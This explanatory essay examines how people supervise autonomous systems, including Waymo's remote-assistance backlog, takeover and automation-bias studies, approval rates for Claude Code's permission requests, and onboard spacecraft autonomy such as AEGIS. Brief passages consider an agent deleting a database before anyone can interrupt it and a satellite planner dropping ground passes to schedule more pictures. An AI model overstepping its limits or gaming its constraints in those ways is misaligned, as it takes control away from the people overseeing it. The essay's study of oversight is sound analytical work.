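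In the invented fleet, cutting the rate from 20 requests an hour back to one would mean about 158 fewer workers were needed, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions is therefore better than hiring enough people to answer them all. However, remote workers would then check fewer junctions. On 20 December police officers were directing traffic at some of them, and a car that applied the four-way-stop rule there without asking for confirmation could drive against an officer's signal. The update should remove the routine questions and leave the unusual ones, but Waymo has not published the rate of requests before and after it.

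At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and described further changes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that these included more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. Waymo also told the hearing that it could now bring in staff more effectively during major incidents, but would not give numbers.

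Putting urgent problems first could have helped the ambulance if workers had known which car was in its way, but it doesn't shorten the queue. The city's fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software so that cars stay away from emergencies. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said at the hearing that he could not commit to this.

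Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. Limiting the number of taxis to what the workers can handle is sound, but it works only if the company acts early. On 20 December, Waymo did not suspend its service until more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew set out for the substation.

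### What regulators asked

The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) gave companies and other parties until 30 January to answer its questions, including how stopped cars had affected police, fire and other emergency services. At a conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later voluntarily released the totals, but not the location or length of each stoppage.

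Without the missing details, a two-minute stoppage in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stoppage in front of an ambulance. The city asked the commission to reject Waymo's claim of confidentiality. It also wants state regulators to make companies write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult local agencies about the plans, test them in joint exercises and update them as the fleets grow. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

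A 2024 California law requires companies to connect first responders who call the hotline to a human operator within 30 seconds, starting no later than 1 July 2026. Compliance is easy to check, but San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the hearing that remote workers sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters reach them. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a federal bill with standards for remote workers' location and qualifications, signal delay and reporting. Only the reporting standards would bear on the backlog in San Francisco, and only if they require companies to disclose how often their cars request confirmation and how long they wait for a response.

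In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that now that Waymo has mishandled a blackout, regulators would be derelict not to demand proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could damage roads, start fires and cut the mobile network. If the network failed, the cars would have to clear the way for emergency vehicles without reaching any remote workers, however many were on duty.

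## How well people take over and approve

More remote workers would have shortened Waymo's queue in San Francisco, but even a supervisor who responds immediately can make the wrong decision. Psychologists have measured how quickly people take over and how well they judge a machine's proposals, mostly with volunteers in simulators. Accident investigators have reconstructed cases in which real supervisors failed.

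### Seconds to take the wheel

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, often while reading, typing or watching a film. When an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 results.

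That figure hides a wide spread, because the average in individual experiments ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest result came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest experiments, which averaged 0.87 seconds, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. To isolate the effect of one change at a time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

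| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

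The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each rest on five studies or fewer. Age made no consistent difference.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, partly because they used it to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Drivers also improved on their second attempt. This is a problem for people who supervise reliable machines, because an operator who almost never has to intervene is in effect always making a first attempt.

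Slow responses matter more for safety than average ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. In one experiment it includes, young drivers in moderate traffic with nothing else to do responded in 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have used 6.2 of the seven seconds available. The published averages also leave out people who never reacted.

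### Why a fast reaction is not yet a good decision

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of its travel. A driver who swerves into the next lane without looking can therefore have a shorter takeover time than one who looks first. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted fast but dangerously, braking or steering too hard.

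Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning, yet researchers found that drivers with that much time still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should work out the warning for each situation:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to react, and the warning times that the researchers recommended left another six seconds. The reaction time that most experiments measure was therefore less than a third of the time drivers needed. Under the timing rule for takeover, the time to harm must cover noticing, deciding and carrying out the manoeuvre. However, if a warning comes very early, drivers may think it is a false alarm and ignore it.

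Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. Those drivers were probably test drivers, whose job was to stay ready, so the gap does not show that ordinary people react faster on real roads.

### Working through a signal delay

With a delayed signal, people change how they work as well as how fast. In the 1960s William Ferrell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked volunteers to move objects with a remote manipulator whose response lagged by up to a few seconds. They gave up steering continuously, made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made the next one. The cost of this strategy is easy to estimate:

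time for the task ≈ time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

A task with 20 waits would take about 50 seconds longer on the Moon, where the round trip is roughly 2.5 seconds. With a delay of 300 seconds each way, the same waits would add three hours and 20 minutes. The strategy also works only if the object stays where it is during each wait, so, like confirmation, it depends on a safe state.

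NASA has tested whole teams under longer delays. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes simulated missions in a mock spacecraft called the Deep Space Habitat, with delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. The scenarios included routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies. Teams worked through each combination of delay and scenario both with the methods NASA uses to run the International Space Station and with added planning and fault-finding software, new displays and rules for talking across the delay.

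Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the flight controllers. The added tools reduced it and made it easier for the two groups to coordinate their work. NASA introduced the software, displays and rules together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Workload is also an indirect measure, because a team can feel less busy and still choose the wrong repair.

In a later seven-month trial on the space station, astronauts managed a water-quality analyser and some laptops themselves, using software for the planning and fault diagnosis that ground teams normally handle. They did this on 22 occasions, and Frank reports that crew and software together succeeded 88 percent of the time with the analyser. That rate is hard to judge without a comparable figure for the ground teams.

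### Accepting a proposal against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposals, or to assume that all is well when it raises no alarm, despite evidence to the contrary. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows bad advice, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affected the responses of 80 students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent of those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

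The effort of checking helps explain the bias. Someone whose adviser is nearly always right saves a lot of work by not looking at the gauges, and loses only when the adviser is wrong. Hobbs and Li report that people tend to begin by assuming that automation is perfect, and may rely on it more when they are overloaded. But people can also lose trust abruptly. One pilot in a study of an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and frequent false alarms have the same effect. A supervisor can therefore come to ignore a machine that asks or warns too often, even if it is usually right.

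### Approval and veto with four drones

Veto takes supervisors less effort than confirmation, because a supervisor who agrees has nothing to do. But the action also goes ahead if the supervisor isn't paying attention. Experiments on people supervising several drones have tried to establish which effect matters more.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, summarise two experiments by Ruff and colleagues that directly compared approval with veto. Participants supervised up to four simulated drones. In the first experiment, people who had to approve each action performed better and understood the situation better than people who had a veto or used manual control. In the follow-up, this advantage disappeared.

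Cummings and Mitchell then ran an experiment of their own, with 12 people who were students, reserve officers in training or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, in two sessions of 30 minutes, after up to two hours of training. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- a table of times and targets, with every weapon armed and fired by hand;
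- a coloured timeline with the same information, also with manual firing;
- the timeline with predictions of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto.

Occasionally the operator received a message that headquarters had withdrawn a target. An operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target that should have been spared.

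The people with a veto did well by most measures. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a fuller report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the veto group's drones spent the least time waiting for attention. The group also answered questions about the current situation best, probably because they had time to look at the screen. But they destroyed more withdrawn targets than the people who used the timeline with manual firing, with or without predictions. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto group let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders, and conclude that a veto may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

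The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. The differences in wrong strikes between the four versions were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group, one careless person could have produced them. The people with the plain table also made more of these errors than those with a timeline, and automation bias can't explain their mistakes because no computer fired for them.

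Workload had a much clearer effect. The operators destroyed seven wrong targets in total in the session with 13 unexpected events, compared with one in the session with seven events. The busier session had more opportunities for error, nominally 36 rather than 24, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

### How often people approve AI agents

AI agents that write software ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file, so many more people now confirm a machine's actions than ever supervised a drone. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of these requests. The company worries that people stop reading what they approve.

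People may well approve requests without reviewing them carefully, but the approval rate can't show it. If nearly every request is reasonable, even a very careful person will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70, for an approval rate of 93 percent. A reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops only about five of the harmful ones.

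Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing how many harmful requests each approves. Testers could measure this by planting requests that a careful user should refuse. The time spent on each request would be weaker evidence, since an expert may need only a second to recognise a harmless command.

Other figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with several hundred sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. In effect, they had moved from confirmation towards takeover. This is reasonable if they watch the work and can undo mistakes, but some mistakes, such as deleting a database, can happen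 before anyone can interrupt the agent.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and a driver-facing camera, and published its investigation in 2019.

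The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

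If an alert had sounded at the moment of detection, a driver with the average takeover time from the experiments would have had roughly 55 metres to brake. A car travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a dry road needs around half that distance. But if the software had sounded an alert for every object it failed to classify, it would have sounded one constantly. The arrangement relied on the driver to see the danger without an alert, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

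Investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. They also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and lacking measures against complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It could have reviewed video of its drivers at work but rarely did.

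Volunteers in takeover experiments know that something will happen within the hour, but a safety driver on a familiar route has good reason to expect an uneventful drive. The safety driver also has very little to do while the car drives itself. Sim and colleagues note in their study of space missions that people perform worse with too little work as well as with too much.

### The Patriot shootings

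During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Mitchell and colleagues cite the shootings as errors of commission and note that crews often ran the Patriot in highly automated modes, in which their role amounted to a veto.

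The Tornado shootdown was closer to a case of confirmation. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and launched.

The crew had a minute, far longer than a driver gets, but almost no independent evidence on which to base a decision. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. JPL's engineers, by contrast, could correct Claude's route at the sand ripples because they had pictures that Claude had not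 seen.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had been trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, in which people can't judge each target in time. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misclassification could put as many misclassified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles on the crews' screens. The board recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

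### What training, workload limits and displays repair

Training can reduce automation bias, but only in part. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000, participants who were taught about the bias and the errors it causes followed wrong advice less often, but they were no better at noticing problems that the computer had not flagged. This makes sense, because a trained person can check the advice they are given but has no prompt to check when the computer misses a problem.

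Practice makes drivers faster, by one second on the second takeover. Part of that gain probably comes from expecting an alarm, since drivers who could anticipate one responded about half a second sooner in the few studies that tested this. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert, and would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover may be urgent. They also want sensors with a longer range, which would give drivers more time to respond.

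The drone experiment most strongly supports limiting workload, but how operators divided their attention also mattered. Cummings and Mitchell describe one overloaded operator who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. These are only two people, but their results suggest that someone who cannot supervise every machine does better to neglect some deliberately.

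Displays can improve or worsen operators' performance. The drone software that predicted busy periods was meant to make planning easier, but its users scored lowest in the busier session. The display highlighted likely bottlenecks but did not show that a forecast 15 minutes ahead was much less certain than one five minutes ahead. Operators treated all the forecasts alike and spent their time asking headquarters to move deadlines, which left less attention for what the drones were doing at that moment. In the quieter session the display did no measurable harm, so a test with only a light workload would not have revealed the problem.

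NASA has tried a display with a more modest aim. Its software for the Orion spacecraft monitors about 2,500 readings and can identify around 3,500 kinds of failure. According to Frank, flight controllers who tried it thought it would help them understand failures faster if they had enough training with it. This is encouraging, but it is only their opinion, and the operators in the drone experiment might also have approved of the bottleneck display before they used it under pressure.

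### From volunteers to spacecraft teams

Most of these results come from people who had an hour or two of practice, worked alone and answered within seconds, whereas spacecraft operators train for months, work in teams and often have hours to respond. Zhang and colleagues think that simulator studies may be right about what makes drivers slower or faster even where the exact times do not carry over, and the same caution seems appropriate here. The figure of 2.72 seconds is no basis for planning a response to a fault on Deep Space 1, whose operators spent most of nine hours on diagnosis. But a first alarm after months of quiet is likely to catch a professional unprepared too.

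Expertise gives limited protection against automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced airline pilots in a simulator made the same kinds of error as students. In the 2000 experiment, pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss what the computer left out. A second reviewer looking at the same screen may trust the computer for the same reason as the first.

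This result should concern teams that treat signatures as a safeguard, but it does not apply fully to teams like the one that reviews rover drives. Its specialists examine different evidence, such as the terrain, the power supply and the state of the wheels, so one of them may catch a problem the others cannot see. They also face much less time pressure while the rover is parked. Nobody has measured how many bad plans such a team approves. Flight teams already rehearse with simulated faults, so they could find out by including a few flawed plans in the rehearsals and counting how many are approved.

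## Spacecraft that choose what to observe

A satellite that photographs the wrong patch of ground usually loses one picture, so its operators can let it choose targets without approval. This low-penalty operation avoids the queue that held up Waymo's cars and doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite looked for eruptions and floods and rescheduled its own images. On NASA's Mars rovers, the AEGIS program picks rocks for a laser to analyse. Dynamic Targeting, which JPL first tested in orbit in July 2025, steers a satellite's camera away from clouds.

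### Eruptions and floods from orbit

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 in November 2000 under the same technology programme as Deep Space 1. Its onboard software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, analysed pictures from an instrument that recorded each scene in many narrow bands of light. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) count the software among the first uses of machine learning on a spacecraft.

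The software searched new pictures for eruptions, flooding, breaking ice and cloud, and for changes since earlier pictures. When it found something, it sent a request to an onboard planner, CASPER. The planner had started with goals sent by operators, and it now revised the upcoming observations so that the satellite could observe the place again on a later orbit. It checked each new schedule against a model of the satellite's resources and limits. If a second observation of a volcano needed the time set aside for a forest, the planner had to move or drop one of the two observations. Another program turned the schedule into detailed commands and adjusted them when something unexpected happened.

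In 2004 the software detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, scheduled another observation and identified the eruption without help (Frost, 2011, *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*). By June 2007 it had acquired more than 10,000 science images and become the mission's main operating software, worth millions of dollars to NASA. It stayed in use until 2017.

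The experiment's own science team reported a more than hundredfold increase in science return. This figure presumably measures the data's usefulness relative to the radio time they used, because the satellite can't have taken a hundred times as many pictures. It sent data down only when the software found an event or a change.

Remote Agent, by contrast, controlled Deep Space 1 for only two short sessions. Frost, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, writes that managers and scientists keep asking how they can be sure that autonomous software will avoid unintended behaviour. They need very strong evidence for software that runs the engine, but software that chooses pictures can go into service with weaker evidence if something else protects the satellite. Ordinary use then provides more evidence of how the software behaves.

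### How a rover picks a rock

The Curiosity and Perseverance rovers carry lasers that vaporise tiny spots of rock, and an instrument identifies the rock's composition from the light this gives off. Scientists normally choose the targets from the rovers' pictures. But after a drive, a rover is surrounded by rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, and it may have hours of daylight left before new commands arrive.

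AEGIS, short for Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science, puts those hours to use. JPL first tried it on Opportunity in 2010, and it has been in regular use on Curiosity since 2016 and on Perseverance since 2022. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*, describe how it works:

1. The rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras.
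2. A component called Rockster finds edges in the picture and groups them into the outlines of rocks.
3. AEGIS measures properties of each rock, such as size, shape, brightness and distance, and discards any that are unsuitable.
4. It ranks the rest by criteria that the operators can change for each run.
5. It marks the centre of the best target and points the instrument there, at once or later.

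A full AEGIS run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on the rover's slow processor. The system can also correct the aim when scientists have already picked the target. JPL puts the typical pointing error at about two milliradians, which is a centimetre at five metres, enough to miss a thin mineral vein.

AEGIS has no data on what a rock is made of when it chooses a target. On Perseverance it normally favours light-toned outcrop, because bedrock there is usually lighter than the soil around it. If there is no outcrop, it commonly picks a loose rock, and where there are a few small dark stones, it may pick the pale soil between them. Sometimes it finds no suitable target and the laser doesn't fire. After one drive, the rover stopped on a slope with the Sun in the camera's view, and AEGIS rejected everything it found. On later drives the operators aimed the first picture away from the west.

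These failures did little harm because there was often no better use for the time. In spring 2026, Curiosity's data arrived too late for a planning session, and the team didn't know exactly where the rover was. Schwenzer (2026) recalls in *Mars Curiosity Blog Sols 4852-4858* that the team included two AEGIS observations in the plan. No one could have picked a rock that day, so even a mediocre choice by AEGIS was a gain.

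### What the 93 percent means

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that AEGIS selected the most desired type of material more than 93 percent of the time over the last 2.5 kilometres of Curiosity's driving into unexplored terrain, compared with an expected rate of about 24 percent without intelligent targeting. This result is often shortened to "93 percent accuracy". Every observation also produced a usable chemical measurement.

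The figure therefore measures how often AEGIS hit the right kind of material, not how often a geologist would have picked the same rock. A dull piece of bedrock counts as much as a remarkable one. Government Executive (2017) gives the period as May 2016 to April 2017. AEGIS had directed the laser instrument 54 times by June 2017, according to *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017), so the percentage probably rests on a few dozen choices. If AEGIS had been right in 51 of 54 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 98 percent.

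Later results are within that range. JPL reports that in its first four years on Curiosity, AEGIS chose the preferred material more than 86 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for blind targeting. Both rates fell, perhaps because the preferred material was scarcer, but AEGIS was still roughly four times as likely as a blind shot to hit it.

The rover also measures more rock. It averaged 255 laser shots per Martian day before AEGIS came into use and 311 afterward, an increase of 22 percent, although JPL reports 25 percent. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

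### Ninety seconds to avoid a cloud

Clouds can block an optical satellite's view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Dynamic Targeting checks for clouds before the satellite takes its picture. JPL tested it on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees, photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead, and passes over it 60 to 90 seconds later.

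CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so within that time it has to analyse the first picture and also swing the camera back down. The swing takes up most of the time, and the satellite begins it before the analysis is complete. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, explain how the software makes its choice. A neural network marks the clouds, and the software averages them along the direction of flight to get a cloudiness value for each position from left to right. It then finds the clearest strip that the camera can cover:

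choose the position x that minimises the total cloudiness from x to x + the width of the view

The software looks up that position in a table, which engineers computed on the ground, to find how far the satellite should roll to one side. The table allows for the Earth's rotation, which moves the ground near the equator east at about 465 metres a second, or almost 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. Without this correction, the satellite could find a gap in the clouds but photograph the clouds beside it.

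The team had flown eight tests by the end of August 2025. At first the steep viewing angle misaligned the colour bands, which interfered with the cloud detector, so the engineers switched to one that used a single band. In July, after the first flight test, JPL described cloud avoidance as proven. The tests showed that the satellite could finish the whole sequence in time. However, the flight report by Chien and colleagues does not compare the number of clear pictures with and without the method, which JPL would need to do to show how much it improves the pictures.

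Avoiding clouds this way is less new than JPL's announcement suggests. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already routinely uses a camera to steer its main instrument around clouds. JPL next aims to find storms, wildfires and eruptions. Few spacecraft can turn their instruments fast enough for this, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025).

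### How engineers keep mistakes small

A program that can point a camera anywhere could do harm by pointing it at the Sun. The simplest protection is to offer the program only acceptable choices. CogniSAT-6 picks from a table of roll angles that engineers prepared for each pass, so an error in its cloud detector can at worst make it select the wrong entry. Earth Observing-1's planner worked from goals that people had set and a model of what the satellite could do.

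AEGIS needs stronger safeguards because Perseverance's laser is powerful enough to leave small pits in titanium, and sunlight can damage the instrument that fires it. Before selecting a rock, AEGIS checks that the laser won't be aimed too close to the Sun or at any part of the rover, using the current positions of the arm and suspension. If the arm or wheels move after selection, AEGIS cancels the observation.

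The rover's own flight software checks the commands again and refuses unsafe ones, whether they come from AEGIS or from people. This second check protects the rover even if AEGIS is wrong. But a refusal can mean losing the observation, so AEGIS is designed to avoid triggering one, much as the Würzburg team trained its network to stay clear of the Safety Cage's limit. JPL reports that AEGIS has never triggered these protections on Perseverance. Earth Observing-1 also had independent fault protection in the flight software beneath the planner.

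Operators can also correct a pattern of bad choices if they have the data to see it. The science team on Perseverance regularly discusses the rocks that AEGIS picks. Keeping the picture AEGIS chose from is just as useful, because it shows the rocks that AEGIS didn't pick. Earth Observing-1's operators lost some of this ability when the spacecraft sent down only the scenes that its software flagged as interesting. From 2007, Spirit and Opportunity similarly examined sets of sky pictures and returned only those with interesting clouds or dust devils.

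Dynamic Targeting makes such a review harder, because a satellite that skips a scene as too cloudy never takes the detailed picture. The look-ahead image is then the only evidence of whether it was right to skip the scene. Keeping a small copy of that image would use some of the storage and radio time that the method is meant to save, but engineers could do it for a sample of the skipped scenes.

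Finally, operators can leave AEGIS out of the day's plan, since it runs only when they include it. They introduced it to Perseverance in stages. In the first tests, in March 2022, the rover photographed the chosen targets without firing the laser, according to Mars Daily's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*. Regular use with standard settings followed in May, and adjustable settings the next February. Unlike takeover, which has to stop the current mistake, leaving AEGIS out of tomorrow's plan comes too late to save today's observation. That delay is acceptable only because each mistake is small.

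The same protections make it easier to try less predictable software. Lupu and colleagues trained a neural network aboard a small satellite, using labels sent from Earth, and let it point the satellite at the Moon. Because the network was trained after launch, engineers could not have tested that exact version beforehand, as InnoCube's team could with theirs. But the satellite has no propulsion and the network only had to find the Moon in a thermal image, so a mistake would probably have produced only some pictures of empty sky.

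### Events that happen once

The loss from a wrong choice is limited to one picture only if the satellite can take a similar one later. It may not get a second chance to photograph an eruption or a storm, and missing the event is then a much greater loss than taking an unneeded picture.

Suppose a satellite examines 10,000 scenes, ten of which contain an eruption. Its detector catches nine of the eruptions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other scenes, which is about 100 false alarms. Each false alarm wastes one follow-up picture, but the missed eruption could easily be the most serious mistake. Accepting another 100 false alarms to catch it might be worthwhile, even though this would lower a simple accuracy score.

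A miss is also the mistake that operators are least likely to discover. If the satellite sent down 100 random scenes that its detector had not flagged, the chance of finding the missed eruption would be only about 1 percent. A better test is to run the detector on old pictures of known eruptions, or to compare its alerts with reports from other satellites and from the ground. A miss at Mount Erebus would have been easier to correct. The volcano has held a lava lake for decades, so the software could have found the heat on another pass.

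Spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system may have no such backup. If the only spacecraft near a comet is pointed the wrong way when a plume erupts, no other record will show what it missed. JPL researchers drew on work with data from Rosetta, which orbited a comet, to show that software could detect plumes as they erupted. Operators on Earth would react too late, so there is still good reason to let the software choose what to observe. But the spacecraft should also take some wide-angle pictures on a fixed schedule, regardless of the software's choices.

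### Losses that add up

Between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel, Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres in 83 Martian days and analysed 112 targets with its laser. AEGIS chose half of them, including every target in 12 of the 48 plans that the team sent during this period. Because it chose so many, the way it selects targets influences what scientists learn about the whole route.

A preference for pale bedrock can leave darker rocks underrepresented even if every choice is sensible. The operators can change the criteria with each plan they send, but Francis and colleagues found that one set works well on varied ground, and the team keeps it for long periods. Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired its laser blindly after a drive. About half of those shots hit soil, which Engadget (2017) notes was also useful. The blind shots were a poor way to study bedrock, but they did not favour one kind of rock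 by design. The team could partly offset the preference for pale bedrock by using different criteria in, say, one plan out of ten.

Avoiding clouds has a similar side effect. The satellite collects fewer useless pictures, but also less information about places and seasons that are usually cloudy. Researchers who use the pictures to estimate, for example, how much forest burns each year would need to know which scenes the satellite skipped.

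An individual choice of target can also matter more when people act on the result. JPL describes a case in which measurements of rocks that AEGIS had picked showed that a site lacked the chemistry the scientists wanted, so the rover drove on without collecting a sample. This saved a lot of time, but if the rocks had been unrepresentative, the team could have left behind a site worth sampling, and rovers seldom turn back. The scientists still made the decision, and they could reduce this risk by choosing one or two more targets before leaving.

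### Power and time

Observations that are each safe can together endanger a spacecraft by leaving it short of energy. Turning, taking pictures and analysing them all use energy, and a satellite that repeatedly turns towards interesting clouds may keep its solar panels away from the Sun. Planners for Dynamic Targeting therefore look for the most valuable set of observations that the energy supply allows. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) describes many existing methods as "greedy", meaning that they choose whatever offers the highest immediate reward. A greedy planner could use so much energy on ordinary storms that too little is left for an exceptional one.

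The Perseverance team deals with this before the rover acts. It usually omits AEGIS when energy is very limited or when another activity needs the same time. It also avoids scheduling arm movements or drives between when the rover selects a rock and when it measures it, because either would cancel the observation. This means a laser shot of little importance can delay the use of the arm. The team decides whether to accept that delay when it writes the plan, so the rover doesn't have to choose between measuring a rock and doing a more urgent task.

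A satellite that reschedules its own work needs the same protection in its software. Operators can reserve energy for safe mode and fix the times of ground passes and engine firings, then let the planner use only the remaining time and energy. The planner should not be able to change those reservations, because dropping a ground pass would let it schedule more pictures.

JPL also plans to let one satellite's analysis direct others, perhaps dozens of them. A leading satellite could spot a storm and alert those behind it in time for a closer look. With a false alarm, every satellite that responded would waste a picture, and all of them might be pulled away from a real event elsewhere. Operators could limit how many satellites a single detection may redirect, and require a second satellite to see the event before more turn towards it.

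## Starlink's automatic collision avoidance

Starlink satellites fire their thrusters to avoid other objects in orbit without waiting for a person's approval. SpaceX, the American company that owns them, has more than 10,000 in orbit and uses them to provide internet access. A collision can destroy two satellites and scatter fragments that endanger many more. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues) lists the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and a defunct Russian satellite among the events that have created the most debris. SpaceX automated the decision to move despite this danger, mainly because an unnecessary manoeuvre carries so little penalty.

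### How people handle a collision warning

*Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the usual routine for American operators. Every eight hours the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit, compares the predicted paths of satellites with its catalogue of satellites and debris. If it predicts that two objects may pass too close, which operators call a conjunction, it sends the operator a message with their expected positions and velocities at the closest point, and the uncertainty in each.

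Analysts then assess the risk, plan a manoeuvre if they need one, and send the plan back to the squadron for screening, because dodging one object can put a satellite in the path of another. Most operators act when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. That probability depends on the size of the objects, how far apart they should pass and how well anyone knows their paths. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, then roughly

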